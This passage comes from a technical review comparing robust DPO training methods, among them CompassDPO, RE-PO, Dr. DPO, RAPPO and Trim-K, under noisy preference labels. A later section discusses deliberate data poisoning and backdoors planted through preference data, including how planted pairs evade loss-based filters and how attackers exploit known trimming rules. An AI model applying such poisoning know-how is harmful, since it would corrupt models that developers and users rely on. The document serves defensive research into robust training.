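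| RE-PO, reliability 80% | 0.086 | 0.232 | Falls to 0 | Starting reliabilities, ideally who gave each label |
| Reversing the two labels | 0.119 | −0.119 | Negative, shrinks to 0 | Which labels are wrong |

All of the alternatives still require a guess about how bad the data are. The guess matters a great deal for rDPO. One estimate for UltraFeedback is a noise rate of 6 percent, while in another, a reward model ranks about 25 percent of the pairs opposite to their labels. rDPO would add 0.07 to every weight at a noise rate of 6 percent and 0.5 at 25 percent.

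The table also shows that Dr. DPO, RE-PO and CompassDPO's cap all give a pair almost no weight once its loss is high enough, which is close to trimming it. They differ from trimming mainly in how they treat pairs with moderately high losses, which probably include many of the hard examples.

### How CompassDPO works

In *wDPO*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine label reversal with a soft cap on the loss, a method they later renamed CompassDPO. Both steps use only the margins and losses of the current batch, so the method needs no outside reward model.

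The first step begins after 30 percent of training and applies the mixture of labels described above to selected pairs that look mislabelled. Reversing the label of a pair with a margin of −2 would cut its loss from 2.127 to 0.127, a gain of 2. In general, the gain equals the size of the negative margin. The sparsemax function turns the gains in a batch into shares that add up to one, most of them zero when a few gains stand out. Multiplying each share by a budget, by default 30 percent of the batch size, and capping the result at 1 gives m for each selected pair.

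How far a label is reversed depends on how many pairs share the budget. In the batch of ten, the budget is 3, so the share for each of the two pairs at −2 would be 1.5. Both get the maximum of 1, which reverses their labels completely. If five of the ten pairs were at −2, each would have an m of 0.6 and a weight of 0.281, and would still push the model weakly towards its recorded label.

In one run with Llama-3.2-3B, this step changed the treatment of 1,469 pairs, about 5 percent of the training set. Liu and colleagues later scored these pairs with a separate reward model, which gave the rejected response the higher score in 1,328 of them, or 90 percent. This suggests that a strongly negative margin marks a disputed label once training is under way. Like the pairs printed in the Selective DPO paper, it also suggests that wrong labels concentrate at the extreme end of the ranking. But the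 reward model may make some of the same mistakes as the trained model, and the figure doesn't cover wrong labels that the step left alone.

The second step caps the high-loss tail. It replaces each loss above the batch's 70th percentile, τ, with

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × τ

If λ and τ are held constant during the update, the pair keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its gradient. λ increases with how far the loss exceeds τ, up to a maximum of 1. The cap is also stronger in batches with more negative margins.

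With the default settings and the first step switched off, λ is 0.97 for each of the two pairs at −2, which leaves them a weight of 0.029. A pair that accounts for a large enough part of the batch's excess loss reaches λ = 1 and gets zero weight. The cap therefore keeps pairs just above the threshold in training but effectively removes the worst ones.

### Does the tail dominate training, and is it worth keeping?

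To make the case for the cap, Liu and colleagues track how concentrated a batch's energy is, where a pair's energy is the squared length of its gradient. They use the share of energy that comes from the 30 percent of pairs with the most, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration from economics, which here is the sum of the squared energy shares. For ten pairs with equal energy, the index is 0.1. In the batch above, if all margins are equally sensitive to the parameters, the two pairs at −2 hold 93 percent of the energy and the index is 0.43.

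In a DPO run with Pythia-2.8B, concentration first fell and then rose, until fewer than 30 percent of the pairs supplied more than half of the energy. Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on this effect. If a share η of pairs has margins of −m or below, and the rest have margins of m or above, the ratio of the first group's energy to the second's is at least

η/(1 − η) × κ × exp(2m)

where κ compares how sensitive the two groups' margins are to the parameters. With η = 0.2, κ = 1 and m = 2, the ratio is at least 13.6.

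The measure exaggerates the imbalance because it squares each gradient. In the example, the two dominant pairs account for 93 percent of the energy but only 65 percent of the gradient weight. The diagnostic plots also compare three epochs of DPO with one epoch of CompassDPO. More importantly, concentration is harmful only if the dominant pairs are bad, because a model that already fits the easy pairs should get most of its remaining gradient from the hard ones.

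Liu and colleagues tested whether the tail is worth keeping, which bears directly on the fourth premise. They compared the soft cap with a version that deletes the same tail from each batch. With Llama-3.2-3B, deleting the tail slightly reduced the rate of unsafe answers, but it also lowered scores on MT-Bench and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and made the model refuse more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that many pairs in the tail still carry useful information.

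The result favours the cap, but the trimming it was compared with was unusually heavy. The tail starts at the 70th percentile, so deleting it removes up to 30 percent of every batch. RAPPO's best setting removed 12.5 percent, all of it from the unaligned subset, and a filter that removed only the worst 5 percent might lose much less. The comparison also covers only one model and only safety preference data.

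### CompassDPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged each model's answer safer than the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.23 | 73.70 | 69.19 | 75.81 |
| cDPO | 45.27 | 72.91 | 59.48 | 67.65 |
| rDPO | 46.54 | 81.30 | 82.13 | 82.74 |
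| Dr. DPO | 57.41 | 83.77 | 82.50 | 88.93 |
| CompassDPO | 59.92 | 85.45 | 84.01 | 90.23 |

On Llama-3-8B, CompassDPO beats DPO by 14.8 points, compared with 13.3 for Dr. DPO and 12.9 for rDPO. Across the four models, CompassDPO beats Dr. DPO by 1.3 to 2.5 points. With about 3,000 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, but this small gain is probably real because it appears in all four models. Training Llama-3-8B with CompassDPO took only about 12 seconds longer than the 47 minutes needed for DPO.

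The much larger gap between DPO and the robust methods may not come entirely from wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels in the Pythia experiment, CompassDPO's lead over DPO in win rate shrank from 15.7 points to 13.3. The lead should have grown if it came mainly from handling wrong labels. The results for unsafe answers favour CompassDPO more. According to one of the two automatic judges, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 9.0 points under CompassDPO, 11.9 under DPO and 14.9 under Dr. DPO.

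Part of the gap may instead reflect how far each method pushes the margins. DPO's gradient weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, while rDPO's never falls below an added constant. Dr. DPO moves divided preferences towards unanimity. cDPO stops widening the margin at a modest size, and it did worse than DPO on three of the four models. A model scores well on a safety benchmark by refusing dangerous requests every time, so a method that pushes harder in one direction should do well even when the labels are clean.

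Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. On harmless requests that only sound dangerous, CompassDPO refused more often than DPO, and Dr. DPO refused most often. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on helpfulness labels from HH-RLHF instead, the win rates were 78.1 percent for DPO, 80.8 for Dr. DPO and 81.3 for CompassDPO, a much narrower range than on safety. However, longer training alone does not seem to be enough, because DPO's validation results stagnated or got worse during the three-epoch run.

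### Estimating the chance that a label is correct

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, replaces a fixed rule about high losses with a probability for each label. Let p be the probability that the model gives the recorded label, and let r be the annotator's reliability, the share of that annotator's labels that are correct. The chance that this particular label is correct is

w = p × r / ( p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r) )

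Training then gives the recorded label a weight of w and the reversed label a weight of 1 − w. Next, the program moves each annotator's estimated reliability towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch. If the model is roughly right, the model and the reliability estimates improve each other, because a better model makes careless annotators easier to identify, and knowing who is careless gives the model cleaner labels.

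RE-PO's main advantage over ranking by loss is that it can give pairs with the same loss different weights, depending on how reliable the annotator is. It gives a pair at −2 a weight of 0.60 if the annotator is 95 percent reliable, 0.23 at 80 percent and 0.05 at 60 percent. A hard example labelled by a careful annotator keeps most of its influence, whereas trimming would delete it.

Cao and colleagues' formula reverses the direction of training only when an annotator's estimated reliability, r, falls below one half, although they write that training flips towards the true preference for a noisy label. The gradient weight under the DPO loss is w − p, and w exceeds p whenever r is above one half, so the label's pull can shrink almost to zero without reversing. This protects hard examples from wrongful reversal, but an annotator with consistent minority tastes could fall below one half, as under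 RGPO.

Many datasets do not record who gave each label. RE-PO can then estimate only one reliability for the whole dataset, which amounts to learning the noise rate during training. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers the true reliabilities, but they assume a model that already matches the true preferences perfectly. RE-PO generally improved DPO and three other preference losses on AlpacaEval 2, by up to 7.0 points.

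### Learning the weights

A trainer can use a second, small network to learn the weights instead of choosing a formula for them. Qu, Li and Yuan start with how large a correction the weights need to make in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026). For example, if random flips turn a 90-to-10 preference into 66 to 34, labels for the popular response need about 4.6 times the weight of labels against it to restore the true odds.

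Nobody knows the true odds, so the small network must be trained on another signal. Most earlier methods of this kind used a set of pairs with trusted labels. Qu and colleagues instead translate prompts into Chinese and back into English, which rewords them but should not change which response is better. The training program tries a weighted update and checks whether the updated model still ranks the responses the same way when the prompt is reworded, counting only pairs on which the model is fairly confident. It then adjusts the small network to make these rankings more consistent.

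They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with randomly flipped preference labels. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the same noisy data. The table gives the percentage of 800 prompts on which each method won, at flip rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent. Ties do not count as wins, so a method can win on fewer than half the prompts and still win more often than it loses.

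| Method | TL;DR summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.1 / 11.1 / 11.0 | 18.6 / 14.4 / 13.1 |
| rDPO | 45.4 / 53.6 / 52.4 | 44.5 / 49.9 / 41.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4 / 60.9 / 49.6 | 60.5 / 60.6 / 39.9 |
| DPO loss × σ(s) | 55.0 / 61.5 / 49.4 | 62.6 / 63.9 / 37.5 |
| Learned weights | 61.6 / 61.1 / 61.1 | 65.1 / 74.0 / 40.6 |

cDPO lost to DPO more often than it won in every column, even though the noise was of exactly the random kind it assumes. The fourth row multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the probability that the model gives the label. It nearly matches Dr. DPO on the summaries, and this is no accident. If the program treats the multiplier as a constant during the update, this is the same method as Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, apart from a scale factor for each batch. If Qu and colleagues used that value of β′, the differences between the two rows, up to about 3 points, show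 how much results can vary by chance.

Only two or three of the learned method's leads are clearly larger than that. It does much better with 40 percent of labels flipped on TL;DR and 30 percent on the dialogues, but elsewhere it is close to a simpler method. It is also sensitive to the confidence threshold for the consistency check. With 20 percent of labels flipped on TL;DR, its win rate was 61.6 percent at a threshold of 0.60, but 54.6 percent at 0.55 and 50.9 percent at 0.70, both below Dr. DPO's.

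The learned weights separate flipped from unflipped pairs when noise is moderate. On TL;DR at 20 percent flips, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On the dialogues at 40 percent flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups. The consistency signal also can't detect systematic errors, because a bias the model has learned usually persists when the prompt is reworded.

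PerpCorrect, by Qu and colleagues, reverses the labels it flags as wrong instead of learning weights. It flags them using the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average loss per token, so, like that average, it can be low for a fluent but false answer.

### Removing flagged pairs or reversing their labels

Two recent experiments on relabelling had different results. One is a benchmark by Yeh and Li, which includes five methods of flagging unreliable pairs that they tested both by removing the flagged pairs and by reversing their labels. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on four datasets and scored its answers with a reward model that none of the cleaning methods had used. Removal gave a higher average reward than relabelling in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

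Reversing labels often did worse than leaving the data alone, and did better in only 3 of the 20 cases, compared with 13 for removing pairs. The best method removed pairs when more than half of six reward models disagreed with the label, and it beat uncleaned data on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF it reached a reward of 8.48, compared with 6.32 without cleaning and 3.18 when the same pairs had their labels reversed.

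Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that this method flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts. Some users only greeted the model, and others asked for product descriptions without giving any product data. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or invented, so swapping their labels does not help. Some other flagged pairs had correct labels, and swapping made them wrong.

These results need some caution because the effects on PKU-SafeRLHF are erratic. Removing only the pairs whose labels conflicted with all six reward models lowered the reward to 3.27, although the larger set that conflicted with a majority includes all of these pairs. Differences between training runs may explain part of this. Also, none of the 13 methods ranks pairs by DPO loss. The closest method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and removes the pairs with the lowest chosen score minus rejected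 score. For a standard reward model, these are the pairs with the highest loss. On UltraFeedback, removing 10 percent of pairs this way lowered the average reward from 4.11 to 3.99, and removing 40 percent lowered it to 3.73. On the other three datasets, the best removal percentage gave a small gain.

The second experiment found a small advantage for repair. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF before any preference training. The Shapley value, after which the method is named, averages a contributor's effect over all possible groups of other contributors, so computing it for training data would mean retraining the model a huge number of times. The audit instead puts a similar pair in the prompt as a worked example, measures how this changes the probability that the model gives the recorded label, and averages the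 change over 15 similar pairs. It then flags the 5.3 percent of pairs with the most extreme scores relative to their neighbours.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It found fault with the flagged pair's label in 32.4 percent of cases, against 14.9 percent for randomly chosen pairs. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the data and measured how often each resulting model's ranking of a test pair matched the label. The last column covers test pairs whose labels Song and colleagues had corrected after Gemini judged them reversed.

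| Training data | All 8,535 test pairs | 142 corrected test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| All flagged pairs deleted | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Confirmed errors repaired | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The filter deleted all 8,344 pairs that the score flagged, though Gemini judged 4,969 of them consistent. The repaired version kept those 4,969, reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs in which both labels under comparison were wrong. It scored highest on the full test set, but only 0.17 points above the filter. On the corrected test pairs, the filter led by 2.1 points, a difference of three pairs. With one full training run per version, neither difference is reliable. It is safer to conclude that wrongly deleting 3 percent of a large dataset did no measurable harm.

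The share of reversed labels that were wrong to begin with may partly explain why the two experiments differ. As in the Selective DPO experiment with reversed labels, reversing every label reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the labels are wrong, and Gemini classified just 32.4 percent of the flagged labels as wrong. Song and colleagues reversed only labels that a strong model had classified as wrong, and they deleted pairs when reversal could not resolve the conflict. Yeh and Li reversed everything their filters flagged, including pairs with hopeless prompts.

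Song and colleagues measured how well the model ranks existing responses, whereas Yeh and Li scored the answers it writes. The audit also reversed less than 2 percent of the labels, while some filters in the benchmark reversed up to 40 percent, so reversal could do far more damage in the benchmark. For methods that use only the loss, these results favour removing pairs over reversing their labels, unless the method reverses only the few most extreme pairs, as CompassDPO does.

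The audit also provides a rare test of DPO loss on naturally occurring errors. At step 100 of 1,254, the confirmed errors and the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared had statistically indistinguishable losses. The two groups had separated by step 200, and at step 1,200 the confirmed errors had an average loss of 0.955, compared with 0.543 for clean pairs. The loss at step 600 ranked errors better than the audit's own score. A randomly chosen error had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean pair about 71 percent of the time, while the audit's score ranked the error higher 66 percent of the time (chance would be 50 percent). DPO loss can therefore help identify errors within a single epoch, but many errors still have relatively low losses.

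### RAPPO and the robust losses

The experiments above do not show how RAPPO compares with these methods on equal terms. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues included RAPPO among their baselines, and neither cleaning experiment tested it. Zhu and colleagues' baselines for RAPPO did not include rDPO, Dr. DPO or any kind of cap.

RAPPO and CompassDPO were both compared with IPO, a preference loss that aims for a fixed margin, and IPO's results suggest how much this omission matters. On Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured a win rate of 70.2 percent for IPO, one point above DPO and 12 points below Dr. DPO. RAPPO's lead over IPO is therefore weak evidence that RAPPO would beat a method designed for unreliable labels. The published scores can't be combined to settle the question because the models, data and measures differ.

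A fair comparison would train RAPPO, Dr. DPO and plain trimming from the same starting model, with the same batch size and number of updates, and tune each equally. Batch size needs particular care because, in the RAPPO experiments, Liu and colleagues found that DPO tended to get worse as batches grew. They suggest that larger batches mix more conflicting pairs, but the smaller number of updates could also explain the decline. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, because deleting the tail made the model both safer and less useful.

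## Deliberately corrupted data

Unlike an annotator who presses the wrong key, someone who wants to change the model's behaviour may know the rule for dropping pairs, and can supply bad examples that fit the rest of the data well enough to be kept. The fifth premise, that nobody has built the data to defeat the rule, therefore needs its own evidence.

Random errors partly cancel because they push the model in different directions and correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them. Deliberate errors can all push it in the same direction. Suppose a furniture shop contributes 300 of 60,000 pairs, and in each one the chosen response is clearer than the rejected one and also recommends the shop. Every label is defensible, so the model learns these pairs quickly and at low loss. The bias is visible only when someone examines the 300 pairs together.

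### TRIM and the attacks that came after it

Trimming has worked against some attackers. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues designed TRIM, a defence for linear regression, in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). It works much like Shen and Sanghavi's procedure but starts from a random subset of the data, and the trainer has to specify how many points the attacker planted.

Let α be the ratio of planted points to clean ones. If TRIM finds the best possible solution, its mean squared error on at least a fraction 1 − α of the clean points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the training loss of a model fitted to clean data alone. With α = 0.2, the error on at least 80% of the clean points is at most 1.25 times that loss, whichever points the attacker plants. But the search may stop at a worse solution, and the guarantee does not limit the error on the remaining clean points, up to a fifth of the total,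 which could be the cases the attacker cares about.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with malicious points making up as much as 20 percent of the data. Their strongest attacks multiplied the error of an undefended model by up to 155.7, and in one model they changed the predicted warfarin dose by a median of 139 percent. TRIM, which removes badly fitted points, kept the error within 1 percent of that of a model trained on clean data. Huber regression, which caps the influence of such points, did far worse, and in one case its error was more than three times that of the undefended model.

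TRIM depended on a good estimate of how much of the training data was poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that underestimating this amount leaves poisoned points in the data, overestimating it removes useful data, and both increase the model's error.

The attacks were also easier to catch than they could have been, because Jagielski and colleagues optimised them against ordinary regression with no filter, which favours planted values far from the line. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, instead designed attacks to get past filters. They studied five defences for linear classifiers, one of which fits a model to all the data and discards the points with the highest loss. Their attacks got past these defences, which had stopped every existing attack they tried.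 With only 3 percent planted data, they raised the error of a spam filter from 3 to 24 percent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 percent.

Planted points can pass a loss filter because the model that computes the losses has also trained on them. If the points reinforce one another, the model fits them and their losses are low. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, so their results are for a strong attacker. They also excluded human inspection from their setup, though it might catch points that a statistical test misses.

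### Loss filters on poisoned language-model data

The few tests on language models support the same conclusion. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attacker swapped 5 percent of the preference labels so that the model would write longer answers. Dropping the 5 percent of training examples with the highest loss weakened the attack, but the model then gave more harmful answers. A plausible reason is that the dropped examples included correctly labeled pairs that taught the model to refuse.

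*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a loss filter on fine-tuning data in which 1 percent of 10,000 examples taught Llama-7B unwanted refusals. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48 percent of the planted examples, about as many as random deletion would remove. According to the paper, the planted refusals had low loss because the model had already learned to refuse during its earlier alignment.

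That explanation implies a weakness in RAPPO, which can't remove a pair when the label matches the reference model's preference. If the reference model already favours refusing, RAPPO won't remove planted refusals, and an attacker with access to the model can check this in advance.

A low loss sometimes indicates that an example was deliberately corrupted. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) studies backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Models usually learn the examples planted to create a backdoor more easily than the clean ones, and most of the examples with the lowest loss are planted. Removing the highest-loss examples from such a dataset would therefore raise the planted share. Removing the lowest-loss examples isn't safe either, because some clean examples have equally low losses and no fixed threshold separates the two groups exactly.

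Detectors that use other signals have a mixed record on preference data. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found detection ineffective because the planted preferences were hard to tell from real ones. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the effect, but this remedy doesn't apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers image generators, statistical filters missed most of the planted pairs, and detection was sometimes worse than chance. *GradSentry* (2026) reports more success on ordinary fine-tuning data. It flags an example as planted if its gradient is spread widely over different directions.

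No published test appears to have run RAPPO or ROPO against preference pairs chosen to evade them.

### Scoring a pair by what a swap could do

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K Robust-DPO, which removes the pairs on which a swapped label could do the most damage, without trying to identify which labels were actually swapped.

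They work with a log-linear model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · ψ). Here ψ is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ holds the parameters that training adjusts. Let v be ψ for the chosen response minus ψ for the rejected one. The model's log-ratio is then θ · v, and the gradient of the DPO loss at margin s is

−β × σ(−s) × v

Swapping the label reverses the signs of v and s, so the gradient becomes

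+β × σ(s) × v

The gradients before and after the swap differ by β × v, because σ(s) and σ(−s) always add up to 1. This difference does not depend on the parameters. With β = 1 and a single feature for which v = 0.8, a pair at a margin of 2 has a gradient of −0.095 before the swap and 0.705 after it. At a margin of 0, the gradients are −0.4 and 0.4, which also differ by 0.8. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses this identity to design attacks.

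The impact score of a pair is β times the length of v. A trainer can compute it once, before training, even from corrupted data, because swapping the labels changes the direction of v but not its length. An attacker who can only swap labels therefore can't hide a pair by lowering its score, though he might be able to lower its loss. The score is near zero for two nearly identical responses and high for two very different ones. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of swaps, and runs DPO on the rest.

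The price is that the most contrasting pairs go first, and these may be the ones that teach the model most.

### The bound in two parts

Yang and colleagues compare the gradient of Trim-K on corrupted data with the gradient of DPO on the full clean data. Let N be the number of pairs and δ the highest score among the pairs that remain. The gap is at most the sum of two terms:

- harm from removing clean pairs, at most (K × δ + the sum of the K highest scores) / N
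- harm from surviving swaps, at most K × δ / (N − K)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1.5, the others have 0.5, and K is 100. The first term is 0.2 and the second 0.056, so the bound is 0.256. Without any defence, the worst that 100 swaps could do is 100 × 1.5 / 1,000, or 0.15. The bound is always higher than the undefended worst case when δ is above zero, because the first term already includes that worst case. The formula therefore can't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. The actual harm from removal may be much smaller than its limit, and it is zero if the remaining pairs have the same average gradient as the full set. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank methods.

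They then divide the bound on the gradient by the curvature of the loss to get a bound on the final parameters. This requires training to stay within a limited distance of the reference model. The curvature can be very small, which makes the bound very loose. A penalty on the squared distance from the reference parameters, called regularisation here, adds curvature but also limits how much the model learns from clean data.

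Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the K highest-scoring pairs. The pair at rank r, counted from the highest score, gets a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), and pairs below the top K keep a weight of 1. In the main experiment, K is 48,000 and τ is 20,000, so the highest-scoring pair gets a weight of 0.09, the pair in the middle of the top K about 0.30, and the last pair in the top K almost 1. A smaller τ brings the method closer to Trim-K, and a larger τ brings it closer to DPO.

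### Four kinds of corruption

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from SHP, with 30 percent of the labels swapped in the corrupted versions. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model DPO learns from the original labels and the model each method learns, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower values are better. WDPO and KLDPO are methods built to handle shifts between training data and later use.

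| Method | No swaps | Random swaps | Swaps on highest scores | Targeted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
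| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The rDPO row shows how much the results depend on which labels are wrong. rDPO's correction assumes that labels are flipped at random at a known rate. It was the best method by a wide margin when the flips were random, but the worst when the same number of swaps were targeted.

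Dr. DPO is the closest method in the table to trimming by loss, since it gives high-loss pairs less weight. Under the targeted attack, it diverged almost four times as far as undefended DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that once the model fits the swapped labels, the clean pairs that contradict them have the high losses, so Dr. DPO gives less weight to the clean pairs instead of the swapped ones. KLDPO gives high-loss pairs more weight and did far better. However, KLDPO and WDPO were about 0.1 away from the clean model in every column, including the one with no swaps, so they may just respond less to the labels.

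Trim-K achieved its best result, a drop in divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, against an attacker who ranked the pairs by the same score and swapped exactly the K pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30 percent of the data, since Trim-K has the same divergence on clean data with the same K. An attacker who knew Trim-K's rule would swap other pairs.

The targeted attack picks swaps that together steer the model towards a particular unwanted policy. Only 42 percent of these swaps were among the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs, so Trim-K removed 20,232 swapped pairs along with 27,768 clean ones. This lowered the share of swapped labels only from 30 to 25 percent, and the result was worse than with no defence. Trim-K with regularisation reached 0.1176, compared with 0.1296 for regularisation alone. Regularisation alone accounts for about 93 percent of the combined method's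 improvement over DPO.

The penalty may have had an unfair advantage here. It pulls the model towards the parameters of a reference model, which Yang and colleagues trained on the same pairs and then used to design the attack. The reference model must therefore have learned from the labels before they were swapped, and a defender whose whole dataset is corrupt has no such model. But regularisation also helped in smaller experiments where all the reference parameters were zero, so this advantage can't fully explain the penalty's benefit.

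To check whether the score itself matters, Yang and colleagues removed the same number of pairs at random, again with regularisation. Under the targeted attack, random removal diverged 0.009 further than removal by score, to about 0.127. Three quarters of the small gain from trimming therefore came from the score. With random swaps or no swaps, random removal was slightly better than removal by score.

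### The cost of a wrong guess

The trainer has to choose K without knowing how many labels an attacker swapped. If K is too low, the guarantee fails. If there was no attack and K is 48,000, the divergence is 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Both are small compared with the 0.069 that regularisation adds on clean data.

Further tests used 6,000 pairs each from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. A targeted attack swapped 20 percent of the labels, and Yang and colleagues varied the assumed share of swapped labels from 0 to 32 percent. On SHP, the divergence of regularised Trim-K fell slightly as the assumed share grew, from 0.039 to 0.036, while that of Trim-K without regularisation rose from 0.074 to 0.089. They also chose the best K for each method by comparing the results with the clean model, which no real defender could do. In eight of nine runs, the best K for unregularised Trim-K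 was zero, which means no trimming.

The size of the attack mattered more than the guess. When 30 percent of the labels were swapped, regularised Trim-K diverged much less than DPO on all three datasets, though at most 0.004 less than regularisation alone. When 5 percent were swapped, regularised Trim-K diverged 2 to 2.6 times as far as undefended DPO. Real attacks may be smaller still. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and other work in which attackers manipulated models by flipping 0.3 percent of the labels.

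### From a log-linear model to a language model

None of these experiments trained a language model. In the main one, a small frozen text encoder turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, and training adjusted 384 parameters on top of them. The encoder truncated the combined prompt and response to 256 tokens. The score was zero for 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs, probably because a long prompt often left no room for the responses. These pairs don't affect training, whatever their labels.

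In a language model, the features change as the model learns, so the shift from a swap is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities at the current parameters. A score computed before training can go out of date, and an exact score requires a gradient over the whole model for every pair. The proofs also don't apply, because they require a loss that is bowl-shaped near the reference model.

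Yang and colleagues also tested a small neural network with eight hidden units on 6,000 SHP pairs, again with 30 percent targeted swaps. The divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for regularisation alone and 0.115 for regularised Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. Adding trimming to regularisation helped more here than in the log-linear model, but the attacker had again chosen the swaps without taking the defence into account.

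The divergence is also an average over ordinary prompts, so a model with a backdoor could score close to zero and still misbehave whenever a user types the trigger.
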